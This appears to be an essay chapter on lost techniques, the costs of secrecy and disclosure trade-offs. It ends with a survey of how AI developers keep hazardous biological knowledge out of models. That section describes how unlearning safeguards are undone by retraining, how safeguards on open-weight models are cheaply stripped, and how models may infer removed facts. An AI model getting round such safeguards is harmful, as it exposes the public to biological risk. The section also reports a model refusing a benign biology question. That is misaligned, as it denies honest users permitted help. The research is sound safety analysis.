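Damascus steel is known for the pale, wavy pattern on its dark surface. Smiths in Damascus forged it into swords and daggers from small ingots of Indian steel called wootz, and the last blades of the highest quality probably date from around 1750. The smiths most likely guarded their methods as a trade secret and taught them only to apprentices. No government was trying to restrict access to the blades.

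In 1998 the metallurgist Verhoeven, the bladesmith Pendray and the retired steel executive Dauksch reported that they could repeatedly make Damascus steel blades. *The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades* traces the blades' pattern to tiny amounts of certain metals in the ingot, above all vanadium. As little as 40 parts per million of vanadium makes hard particles in the steel gather into bands as the smith repeatedly heats and hammers it. Six of the seven old blades they analysed contained at least that much vanadium, and the seventh had enough manganese to produce the same effect. They were lucky that the iron they had bought for their experiments contained vanadium from a Canadian ore.

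This result suggests how the craft disappeared. An ingot with the right impurities looks exactly like one without them. A master could teach an apprentice how to forge the brittle steel and grind it to bring out the pattern, but not which ingots to choose, because he did not know himself. If the right Indian ore ran out, the method would have stopped working, and smiths would have had no reason to pass it on. By the time similar ore turned up again, nobody would have known how to use it. Fogbank's makers also depended on an impurity without realising it.

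The explanation of the pattern has better support than the explanation of the loss. *Damascus Steel Revisited* describes later experiments with ingots cooled at different speeds, in which Verhoeven, Pendray and colleagues again found that impurities produced the bands. But in 1998 they lacked the measurements of Indian ores needed to test whether a change of supply had ended the craft. National Geographic's *Carbon nanotechnology in an 17th century Damascus sword* describes another team's claim that the same impurities helped form microscopic tubes of carbon in the steel. If so, the smiths were making a second structure that they could not have described to anyone.

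The lost method was not superior to modern steelmaking. The three genuine wootz swords that Verhoeven and colleagues tested for hardness scored between 5 and 37 on the Rockwell C scale, while modern knife blades usually score above 55. By the time anyone could reproduce the pattern, steelmakers had long been able to make harder blades without it.

### Roman concrete

Roman builders made their harbour concrete from lime and volcanic ash. According to *Naturally Derived Cements Learned from the Wisdom of Ancestors*, a 2023 review, harbour structures along the Italian coast have held together for 2,000 years in seawater.

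The Romans did not keep their mortar recipe secret. The architect Vitruvius published mix proportions in the first century BC, and *Discovery of a Roman Quarry for Pozzolanic aggregates in the Euganean Hills* notes that he and Pliny the Elder both distinguished between two main kinds of ash. The ash was also carried far from its source. Dilaria, Ricci and colleagues (2024), in *Vitruvian binders in Venice*, identified ash from the Naples area in a Roman cistern now under the Venice lagoon. *Sustainable Mortars for Application in the Cultural Heritage Field* says that builders without ash used crushed brick, which made a weaker mortar, and that the high-strength Roman mortar lasted until the Middle Ages.

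Roman concrete probably declined more because of money and trade than because people forgot how to make it. After the western empire collapsed, few rulers could pay for large harbours or ship volcanic ash over long distances. Medieval scribes kept copying Vitruvius's recipe after builders had stopped using it.

The recipe may also have been incomplete. Vitruvius describes adding water to the lime before mixing in the other ingredients. In December 2025 a team led by Admir Masic of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a different method at a building site in Pompeii abandoned when Vesuvius erupted in AD 79. The MIT News article *Pompeii offers insights into ancient Roman building technology* says the team found a pile of dry ash already mixed with quicklime, which gives off heat when water is added. Masic thinks this "hot-mixing" left lumps of lime in the concrete that later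 dissolved and filled cracks. He has a commercial interest in the result because he started a company that applies Roman methods to modern concrete. Live Science cautions that it is hard to tell how widely the Romans used hot-mixing.

Zhu, Chae and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about similar lumps in concrete from a second-century latrine at Hadrian's Villa, near Rome. In *Mineralized carbonates contribute to the millennial durability of Roman concrete*, they found no direct evidence of deliberate hot-mixing. They think unevenly burnt lime and slow reactions with carbon dioxide better explain the lumps. Over the centuries, these reactions filled pores and cracks with calcite, the main mineral in limestone, which became the principal binder. The two findings are compatible, because builders at different sites may have worked differently. Pompeii provides stronger evidence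 of what workers did, because the unused ingredients survive there.

Both teams studied concrete made on land. In harbour concrete, the ash reacts with seawater as well as lime, and Marie Jackson and her colleagues reported in 2017 that minerals kept growing inside it long after it set. Builders could not have recorded this growth because they had no way to see it.

Modern engineers have recovered much of the chemistry of Roman concrete, and their own concrete sets within hours. Whether modern concrete is also more durable depends on what is compared. Zhu and colleagues point out that modern structures deteriorate mainly because the steel inside them rusts, and Roman concrete contained no steel. The surviving Roman structures are also a biased sample, because those that crumbled can no longer be studied.

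### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is the usual example of a country that gave up a weapon on purpose. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and within decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that the Japanese almost entirely gave up guns for more than two centuries after 1637.

Japanese historians of firearms rejected this account. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell, 2009) examined villages around Edo, now Tokyo, and found that guns were surprisingly common. Farmers used them to scare off or kill animals that damaged crops, and for much of the period people thought of them as farm tools. People came to see guns clearly as weapons only from the 1840s, when they feared masterless samurai and other sources of disorder. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government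 of the time, did restrict guns. It counted them and confiscated many, according to Samurai Archives, an online reference site.

The Japanese neither lost nor hid their knowledge of guns. They used guns against people less, in large part because the country was at peace. The Tokugawa had won the civil wars, limited foreign contact and faced no serious military rival, so they had little reason to develop better weapons. The arrival of American warships in 1853 gave the government a reason, and Japan rearmed within a few decades. Political control can restrain the use of a weapon for a long time even when thousands of people own one, but a state with armed competitors does not have the conditions that let the Tokugawa do it.

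### How small populations lose skills

A community can also lose a skill without any secrecy, war or shortage. In a model the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners end up less skilled than that person, but a few happen to do better. A large population has more learners, so it is more likely to include one who is at least as skilled as the person they copied. In a small population, the best learner usually falls short, and the skill declines.

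Henrich writes the change in average skill per generation as −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*), where *α* measures how far a typical copy falls short, *β* measures how much learners vary, and *N* is the number of people learning from one another. The average skill holds steady when *N* equals exp(*α*/*β* − 0.577). That is about 1,700 people if *α* is eight times *β*, and about 12,400 for a harder skill with *α* ten times *β*.

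His main case is Tasmania. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and perhaps 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish but stopped doing both thousands of years before European contact. A population of 4,000 could keep the easier skill in the example but not the harder one.

Dwight Read, another anthropologist, objected in 2006 that the Tasmanians may simply have stopped needing some tools. He argued that differences in environment and in the risks of finding food explain hunter-gatherers' tools better than population size does. Giving up fishing might have been sensible if seals, shellfish and birds provided more food for the effort. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and his colleagues disputed the assumption that everyone copies the best performer, since children in many hunter-gatherer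 societies learn mainly from parents and other relatives. Population size matters much less if learners cannot choose the best teacher in the whole population.

Henrich's model has some independent support. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten Pacific island societies in 2010 and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. But ten societies are a small sample, and the result does not establish why the Tasmanians stopped fishing. The model is more convincing as an account of how skills can disappear than as an explanation of the Tasmanian case.

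It also suggests that if written instructions reduced the typical copying error for the harder skill from ten times *β* to three times *β*, the number of learners needed to preserve it would fall from about 12,400 to 11.

### Why published science is harder to lose

Greek fire is the only one of these techniques that a state deliberately kept secret and that suffered a lasting loss, and problems with the oil supply may have caused that loss. The smiths of Damascus also kept secrets, but their craft probably ended because their ingots changed. Roman builders had a published recipe, and their technique fell out of use because they lost their customers. These cases give little support to the idea that suppression often works. They cannot show that it never works, because a completely suppressed technique might have left no blades, walls or chronicles to study.

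A craft is much less likely to die out when many workshops know it independently. Suppose each workshop has a 10 percent chance per generation of closing without a successor, and no new ones open. After ten generations, a craft that began with three workshops has a 28 percent chance of having died out. With 100 workshops, the chance is practically zero, unless something such as an exhausted mine closes them all at once.

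Published science is rarely vulnerable to this kind of loss. Libraries and private computers hold many copies of an important paper, and students in many countries learn the methods it depends on. Laboratories can buy ingredients of known purity from several suppliers, and can analyse a sample when a method stops working. A classified process that only a few people carry out at one plant is much more vulnerable, as the old crafts were. A catastrophe that destroyed both universities and industry could make this vulnerability widespread again.

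Losing a recipe also gives less protection than it once did, because a chemist can aim for the same effect without knowing the original method. Metallurgists spent more than 150 years trying to reproduce Damascus steel because they wanted its particular pattern, but anyone who only wanted a good blade could buy one made another way.

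## What secrecy costs those who keep the secret

A craft that only a few workshops know can disappear when they close. Because a secret research programme involves so few people, its members are less likely to notice their mistakes and more likely to repeat work that someone else has already done. These problems arise even if the secret never leaks. Secrecy may also harm the people it is meant to protect, because doctors and programmers often need the same information as an attacker.

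### Errors that survive

Scientists find many mistakes by reading each other's work and trying to repeat it. Quist points out that any expert can examine a published paper, whereas a classified report may reach only a few readers, and perhaps none of them knows the subject well enough. If each qualified reader has a 10 percent chance of spotting an error, the error has a 59 percent chance of getting past five readers and almost no chance of getting past 100.

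The botulinum toxin whose sequence scientists withheld in 2013 is a small example. A team at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later found that the supposed new type was a hybrid of two known ones, and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. Secrecy did not cause the original mistake, but for well over a year health officials had reason to fear a poison they could already treat. Lewis and colleagues quote Keim's commentary on the finding, which argued that scientists who identify a danger also have a duty to let others work against it.

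### Work that others cannot use

People who do not know about a secret result may spend time and money rediscovering it. A 1946 report on American wartime science, quoted by Quist, noted how often enemy scientists had independently discovered closely guarded techniques. It concluded that secrecy had "merely slowed down our own production and decreased our time advantage". The United States released its wartime research on microwave electronics and computing in 1946, which is said to have increased its lead in both fields.

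Compartmentalization creates the same problem inside an organisation. In an ordinary laboratory, a few well-connected scientists bring in ideas from outside and pass them to colleagues. Quist explains that a scientist in a classified field may be unable to discuss a problem with someone in the next group who has the same clearance but no official need to know.

Secrecy put workers in danger at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project. Richard Feynman's 1975 talk, *Los Alamos from Below*, describes how a visiting physicist, Emilio Segrè, saw workers there moving containers of uranium solution without special care. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. Nobody had told them that a much smaller amount could start a chain reaction in water, which would not explode like a bomb but could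 kill people nearby with radiation. Feynman inspected the plant and found dangerous accumulations of uranium. Oppenheimer had told him that if the army objected to explaining the physics, he should say Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there knew how it worked. The army gave way, and engineers redesigned parts of the plant.

Feynman thought that a list of rules would have failed, because people who do not understand a rule cannot apply it to a situation its author did not foresee. He was telling an entertaining story thirty years after the event, so some details may be wrong.

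He also described young soldiers at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They completed three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they completed nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. The explanation clearly motivated them, and they began working at night and inventing better methods. But they also started running several problems through the machines at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from knowing the purpose.

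The same rules can keep two agencies from combining what they know. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had an American visa. The FBI did not begin looking for him until late August 2001, and less than three weeks later he helped hijack one of the planes in the September 11 attacks. The commission that investigated the attacks wanted agencies to share far more information. The agencies did share more, and in 2010 an army analyst, Chelsea Manning, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network that the armed forces and the State Department both used.

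### People kept out

Secret laboratories find it harder to recruit good scientists. Researchers usually want the respect of others in their field, which they earn mainly by publishing. According to Quist, the Atomic Energy Commission complained in 1949 that many scientists avoided its projects because they expected to do only classified work. A Defense Department report in 1970 said that highly classified laboratories were finding it increasingly hard to attract "the most brilliant and capable minds".

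Vetting also excludes people who would have joined secret work. According to a review of Wellerstein's book in the Los Angeles Review of Books, the FBI investigated more than 140,000 people in under two years after the Atomic Energy Act, and many left-wing physicists lost their jobs and clearances. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, was one of the people who knew most about rockets. In 1950 the US government withdrew his clearance because it suspected him of communist sympathies. It held him under restrictions for five years and then let him go to China, a rival of the United States, where he led the development of Chinese missiles.

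### Why officials classify too much

Officials may lose their careers for releasing something harmful but rarely suffer for withholding something harmless. Suppose releasing a document has a 2 percent chance of doing 100 units of damage and would otherwise bring the public 10 units of benefit. On average, the public gains nearly 8 units from release. But the official gets none of the benefit and would take most of the blame for any damage, so withholding the document is safer for the official. The American rule that officials in serious doubt should leave information unclassified does little to change this incentive.

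The procedure for US patents during the Second World War made caution even more likely. The Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret, and *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) explains that four agencies reviewed the applications. Any one of them could impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to lift it. The most cautious agency therefore decided whether an invention stayed secret, just as one worried laboratory can block a result when publication needs unanimous consent. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave an order in place. One agency's records cover 4,837 orders and note only 311 cancellations.

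Some officials use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. In a 1947 memorandum that mentioned no foreign enemy, the Atomic Energy Commission asked staff not to release documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Doctors had injected patients with plutonium, and the commission kept the records secret. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case against publishing the Pentagon Papers, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication, and that classifiers mainly feared embarrassment.

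Secrecy can also prevent officials from defending themselves. In the 1960 presidential election, John F. Kennedy said the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States. American spy flights had produced evidence against this "missile gap", but the flights were secret, so the governing party's candidate could not use it. Kennedy won narrowly, and Quist thinks classification may have affected the result.

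In 1997 a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reported to Congress and the president on government secrecy. It described secrecy as a form of regulation whose rules the public cannot see. It wanted a law to set the principles of classification, but Congress did not pass one. The commission also argued that "secrets can be protected more effectively if secrecy is reduced overall". People who handle many trivial secrets may stop taking the important ones seriously.

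The commission also brought about the release of the Venona files. From 1946, American code-breakers read messages that identified Soviet spies in the United States. Moscow soon learned of the project from a spy inside the code-breaking agency, but the American public heard nothing until the 1980s and spent decades arguing over who had been a spy. Secrecy still had some purpose, since knowing about the project would not have told Moscow exactly which messages the Americans had read.

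American agencies made about 50 million decisions a year to classify material in the mid-2010s, nearly all of them by applying earlier decisions to new documents. The Los Angeles Review of Books reports that officials review about 100 million old pages a year for release, but new secret documents appear faster than that. The government's estimate of the cost of secrecy rose from $5.2 billion in the 2000 financial year to about $18.4 billion in 2017. After inflation, that is roughly two and a half times as much, though part of the rise may come from changes in what agencies count. Quist notes that in 2000 only about 5 percent of the government's share of the cost went on managing classification, which includes deciding what to classify. He suggests that spending more on those decisions might reduce the total.

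### Do secret institutions decay?

Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineer who had led an industrial research laboratory, thought secrecy does more harm the longer it lasts. In *The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz (1989) took up Niels Bohr's remark that secrecy is the best weapon of a dictatorship, while a democracy should use openness. Teller (1987) had reported a similar remark by Bohr in *Secrecy in Science*. Kantrowitz accepted that submarine positions should stay secret, but he was writing about how military technology develops during a long peacetime rivalry.

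He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to protect for money or prestige. In open science, a critic can attack a cherished error in a journal or at a conference. In a secret project, the critic has to persuade the same managers whose reputations depend on the error, so the outcome is more likely to depend on political strength. New ideas face a similar obstacle, because an inventor the managers ignore cannot win support outside the project.

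Kantrowitz then argued that abuse spreads. When people see colleagues go unpunished for using secrecy to win a budget dispute or conceal a delay, they do the same, and rules against such behaviour become harder to enforce. Because this takes years, a new organisation that recruits from open institutions in an emergency can benefit from secrecy for a while, as its staff still have the habits they learned there. He explained American success in the Second World War this way, and was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the country had entered the war with an old and corrupt secrecy system.

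Richard Tolman's declassification committee had reached a similar view in 1945. It saw good reasons to conceal much scientific information if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought concealment would weaken the country "disastrously" over perhaps twenty years.

The Manhattan Project's success is therefore a weak objection to Kantrowitz, who expected secrecy to work in a short war. Los Alamos was also unusually open internally. Agencies that have worked in secret for decades provide a better test. GCHQ, which dates from 1919, discovered public-key cryptography more than fifty years later. By the mid-1970s its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), was more than twenty years old and could still do original work. It already knew of differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers by comparing how they encrypt slightly different messages, which academic researchers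 published only around 1990. But GCHQ made little use of public-key cryptography, whereas the Americans who rediscovered it founded an industry. This fits Kantrowitz's claim that secret hierarchies are slow to adopt new ideas.

The NSA had objected to open cryptography research because it might show other countries that their own codes were weak. Kantrowitz replied that the agency was admitting that a handful of mathematicians working in public could find things that a foreign government's secret experts would miss. If so, they might also find things that the NSA had missed.

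Secret aircraft projects give mixed evidence on whether secrecy harms the work. The F-117 stealth aircraft flew in 1981, less than three years after the air force ordered its development, and the government did not acknowledge it until 1988. In April 1990 the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, told Congress that the navy's A-12 attack aircraft, also highly secret, was going well, but he cancelled it the following January because it was far over budget and behind schedule. Projects that are not secret also overrun, so secrecy may not have caused the A-12's problems.

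*Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the essay persuasive but criticizes it for offering few examples and even fewer sources. It also asks why private companies, which develop most products in secret, do not decay in the same way. One answer is that a company eventually has to sell its product, and customers will expose a bad one, while a weapon may never be tested by use.

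A commenter on the post accepted that secrecy is costly but saw no sign that defence agencies had become dramatically worse between the 1950s and the 1980s. The main dispute is whether the cost grows over time, because a steady cost and a growing one lead to different policies. Suppose secrecy brings 10 units of benefit a year and initially costs 4 units a year. If the cost stays at 4, secrecy is worth keeping indefinitely. If it grows by 5 percent a year, the annual cost exceeds the annual benefit after about 19 years, and the total cost matches the total benefit after about 34. Nobody has measured the growth rate, and at 1 percent the annual cost would not exceed the annual benefit for more than 90 years.

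### What happened to secret patents

Some of the losses can be measured from patent records. The Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the Second World War, covering roughly one in 25 applications. An inventor who received one could not publish, sell or license the invention, and had no right of appeal. On 30 November 1945 the government cancelled nearly all the orders still in force. Secrecy might therefore have lasted five years for an invention from 1940 but only a few months for one from 1945.

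Gross used this difference to estimate the effect of longer secrecy. He compared secret patents with others from the same field and year, and counted how often later patents cited them. Among inventors who were not government research contractors, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited than those from 1940, and received about 1.65 times as many citations. Most of the difference came from inventions made three or four years after the original, and it later faded. This suggests that secrecy delayed a generation of further work but did not make people permanently forget the original inventions.

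Companies that received many secrecy orders in a field were also more likely to stop patenting in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without a government research contract. Gross cannot be certain they invented less, because some may have kept their inventions as trade secrets instead. He detected no loss of citations for the contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. Limited sharing may have prevented much of the damage, though having the government as a customer probably helped too.

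The secrecy orders seem to have kept the technology hidden. Gross took words that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war and traced them through other patents and books. Words from secret patents became noticeably more common only from 1945. He also searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont. About 10 percent of new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946.

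In *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?*, De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2023) studied 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that the US government had temporarily kept secret under secrecy orders. Nobody can cite a secret patent, so they examined the earlier public inventions on which the secret ones had built. They matched 1,313 of these with 3,176 similar inventions that had led to public patents. While an order was in force, the inventions behind secret patents led to about 40 percent fewer further inventions than the comparison group, and some of the shortfall continued after the order ended. Companies outside the defence industry also produced less. But the government did not choose at random which patents to keep secret, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the matching missed.

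A fall in further invention is sometimes desirable when the knowledge is hazardous, since secrecy orders are partly meant to stop outsiders from improving weapons. But the same order may also stop them from inventing a detector or a safer industrial process, and neither study separates helpful inventions from harmful ones.

### When defenders lose more than attackers

Defenders lose most from secrecy when attackers are likely to have the information anyway. Let *q* be the chance that an attacker has it or will find it, and let *d* be the share of the harm that defenders could prevent if they had it too. If nobody tells the defenders, the expected harm is *q* times the damage of an undefended attack. If the information becomes public and the attacker is certain to learn it, the expected harm is (1 − *d*) times that damage. Publication is therefore better when *d* is greater than 1 − *q*. Defenders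 would have to prevent more than 20 percent of the harm if *q* is 80 percent, and more than 95 percent if *q* is 5 percent.

Telling defenders about a software flaw is often better than keeping it secret, because the maker can write a repair quickly and send it to millions of users. If attackers have a 10 percent chance each year of finding a flaw, they have a 65 percent chance of finding it within ten years, but less than a 3 percent chance of finding it within 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, therefore normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

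The NSA reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years to use it for spying. It warned Microsoft after someone stole its tool for exploiting the flaw, and Microsoft released a repair in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, criminals or a foreign state used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked users out of their files and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service. The hospitals could have installed the repair, so the NSA was not solely responsible, but an earlier warning would have given them years instead of two months to do so.

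Secrecy about differential cryptanalysis also left some defenders vulnerable. The IBM engineers who designed the American encryption standard knew of the method and made their cipher resistant to it. Designers elsewhere did not know of it, and in 1987 the Japanese company NTT introduced a cipher called FEAL, which academics broke easily once they had rediscovered the method.

Withholding information hurts attackers more than defenders when attackers are unlikely to find it themselves and defenders cannot act on it quickly. A vaccine may take years to develop and longer to distribute, whereas someone with the right equipment might misuse a published result much sooner. Defenders who are far more skilled than their opponents also have good reason to keep their discoveries private. The commenter on Kantrowitz gave the example of an FBI team that looks for weaknesses terrorists could exploit.

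Telling only selected defenders can be better than either silence or publication. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of getting the information if everyone stays silent, while publication would give it to the attacker but let defenders prevent 80 percent of the harm. The expected harm is then 5 percent of the undefended damage under silence and 20 percent after publication. If telling a few trusted laboratories raises the attacker's chance to 8 percent but lets the laboratories prevent 60 percent of the harm, the expected harm falls to 3.2 percent. This works best when a small group can build the defence for everyone, as a software maker can. It works less well for bird flu, where hundreds of laboratories may need the details.

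## Keeping hazardous knowledge out of AI models

An AI language model can pass hazardous information to people its developer has never met. To prevent this, developers can train the model to refuse certain requests, try to remove the information after training, or keep it out of the training text, which is called data filtering.

### How a model comes to hold knowledge

A language model consists largely of numbers called parameters, or weights, and the leading models have many billions of them. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a program feeds the model huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. The model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word), and the program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. A model that reliably completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris" has in effect stored that fact. But the fact is spread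 across many parameters that the model also uses for other things, so nobody can simply find it and delete it.

Developers then train the model further to answer questions and decline some requests. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) argue that this later training mostly draws out abilities the model already has, and that abilities learned in pretraining are extremely hard to remove.

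A model that refuses a request may still contain the answer. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also use separate programs to block suspicious requests and answers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of OpenAI's flagship model that rarely refused one set of hazardous requests when those programs were off. OpenAI corrected this before release, and every version with full safeguards refused the requests.

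Nobody can enforce such outer defences on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says that her team found open-weight models roughly as capable as the leading closed ones, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy.

Refusals also affect people with good reasons to ask. The blog post *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, September 2026) compared models' answers to a question about a technique for analysing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while an older Claude model and four open-weight models answered. One question is a very small test, but the refusal would have inconvenienced an honest user without stopping anyone willing to try another model.

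Removing knowledge after training is often called unlearning. One of the strongest methods, circuit breaking, changes the model so that hazardous text no longer produces its usual internal activity, which scrambles the model's handling of the subject. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that at most several hundred steps of further training (each step is one adjustment of the parameters) had consistently undone earlier safeguards of this kind. They think it is hard to change what the model learned in pretraining with such methods.

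### Training a model that never read the text

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether filtering would last longer. They began with a list of warning terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A simple program searched every training document for these terms, and about 92 percent contained too few to need a further check.

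The rest could go to a classifier, a program the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to estimate how likely a text was to contain the unwanted knowledge. It could keep an ordinary biology text that mentioned pathogens, and it used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model.

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the strongly filtered version, they removed every document that the word list had flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage that used more specialised text. For the weakly filtered version, they used the classifier in the final stage and removed only about 5 percent of that stage's documents.

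The team tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to be close to dangerous knowledge but harmless in themselves. Each question has four answers, so guessing should score 25 percent, but the team found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a harder test of 1,076 questions in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. They did not test whether the models could help anyone make a weapon.

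The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. Filtering also lowered scores on the multiple-choice questions, though circuit breaking lowered them slightly more. The team found no apparent loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 school and professional subjects.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best earlier safeguards. Further training on unrelated text, which companies often do for innocent reasons, quickly weakened circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge the filtered models lacked.

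O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many, since someone able to retrain a model at all can usually continue for longer. They expect the main difficulty to be collecting good text. Even the harmless proxy questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. A state could meet these requirements with little difficulty, though they would be a serious obstacle for one person.

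Filtering did not stop a model from using information that someone gave it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts. The two methods together gave the best protection overall, but no defence, including this combination, withstood the team's strongest combined attack.

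A model that can only use supplied text adds little if the user could find and understand the same text alone, but it adds more if the text is hard to follow and the model can explain it. O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for this weakness in closed models, where a company could keep sensitive reference material in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for a trusted user.

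Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out offensive or harmful text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness does not depend on precise knowledge. They also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training text, but this did not improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores.

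Filtering creates its own attention hazard, because it produces a collection of the texts the developer considers most worrying. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but not the text they had filtered out.

### Filtering word by word

Removing whole documents is wasteful. If a long article contains one hazardous paragraph, the developer has to discard the whole article or keep the paragraph. Models can also learn from short passages. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained an early model, GPT-2, on English web pages, and it still learned some French from phrases quoted in them.

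They therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. In one version, the model could read a medical token but did not learn to predict it. In the other, they replaced the token with a blank marker.

Removing individual medical tokens from the training data harmed a model's ability in biology less than removing whole documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. Filtering also became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

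If developers quadruple the computing they use for training every year, a filtered model with a 7,000-fold handicap would match the unfiltered models of about six years earlier, and one with a 30-fold handicap would match those of about two and a half years earlier. The delay would be longer if the handicap kept growing with model size. It would be shorter if large models learned the subject from the few passages that a filter missed, a risk that Rathi and Radford take seriously. They found that even a poor classifier could work well if set to remove more text.

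After refusal training, the token-filtered models were better at refusing medical questions than the unfiltered ones, although some researchers had worried that a model must know a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. The filtered models were also about ten times as resistant to retraining as models treated with a leading unlearning method.

Medicine may be easy to filter because it is a large subject with a distinctive vocabulary. Hazardous virology uses much the same words as vaccine research, so a filter is more likely to confuse the two. Results from models of this size don't show how well the method would work on the largest ones.

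### Can a model rebuild what is missing?

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argue in the Google DeepMind paper *UnUnlearning* (2024) that even if a filter works perfectly, a model may be able to rebuild the removed concept from its remaining knowledge. They imagine a developer who wants a model to know nothing about tigers. The model still understands cats, size and stripes, so a user can describe a big striped cat and ask about that. The developer could remove stripes as well, but then the model would no longer understand zebras.

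Their objection applies even to a model that has never read about tigers, which they regard as the best result any unlearning method could achieve. They conclude that developers also need to check what users ask and what the model answers. However, a malicious user may infer from a refusal that the request is worth pursuing.

The paper offers an argument and illustrations, not measurements, and the argument is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than others. Many hazardous ideas, like the idea of a tiger, can be described in a sentence, but a model can't reconstruct long, exact data such as an arbitrary genetic sequence from a short description. The user in the example also has to know roughly what a tiger is before describing one, so the model supplies only the consequences of the idea.

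An experiment from the same year did not need a user to supply the idea. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues further trained language models on the distances between known cities and one identified only by a code. No training document revealed which city it was. Afterwards the model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, such as which country it was in. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could sometimes say whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function could define it.

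This suggests that a developer might remove every statement of a hazardous fact and still leave enough hints for a model to infer it. But the experiment made inference easier than it would normally be. The training examples were all hints about the same thing, whereas hints about a real secret would be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences. The models also knew about Paris beforehand and only had to connect it with a code. Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns. However, GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5, so the risk is likely to grow as models improve.

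A developer can filter the hints too, but this removes more harmless text. If a fact follows from ten ordinary results, removing it completely may make the model less accurate about several of them.

### Restricting the most hazardous biological data

Some AI models learn from biological data such as genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that these models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from outside them. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, excluded data on pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data, according to Euronews (2026). However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that the protection from filtering has not proved durable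 in biological models.

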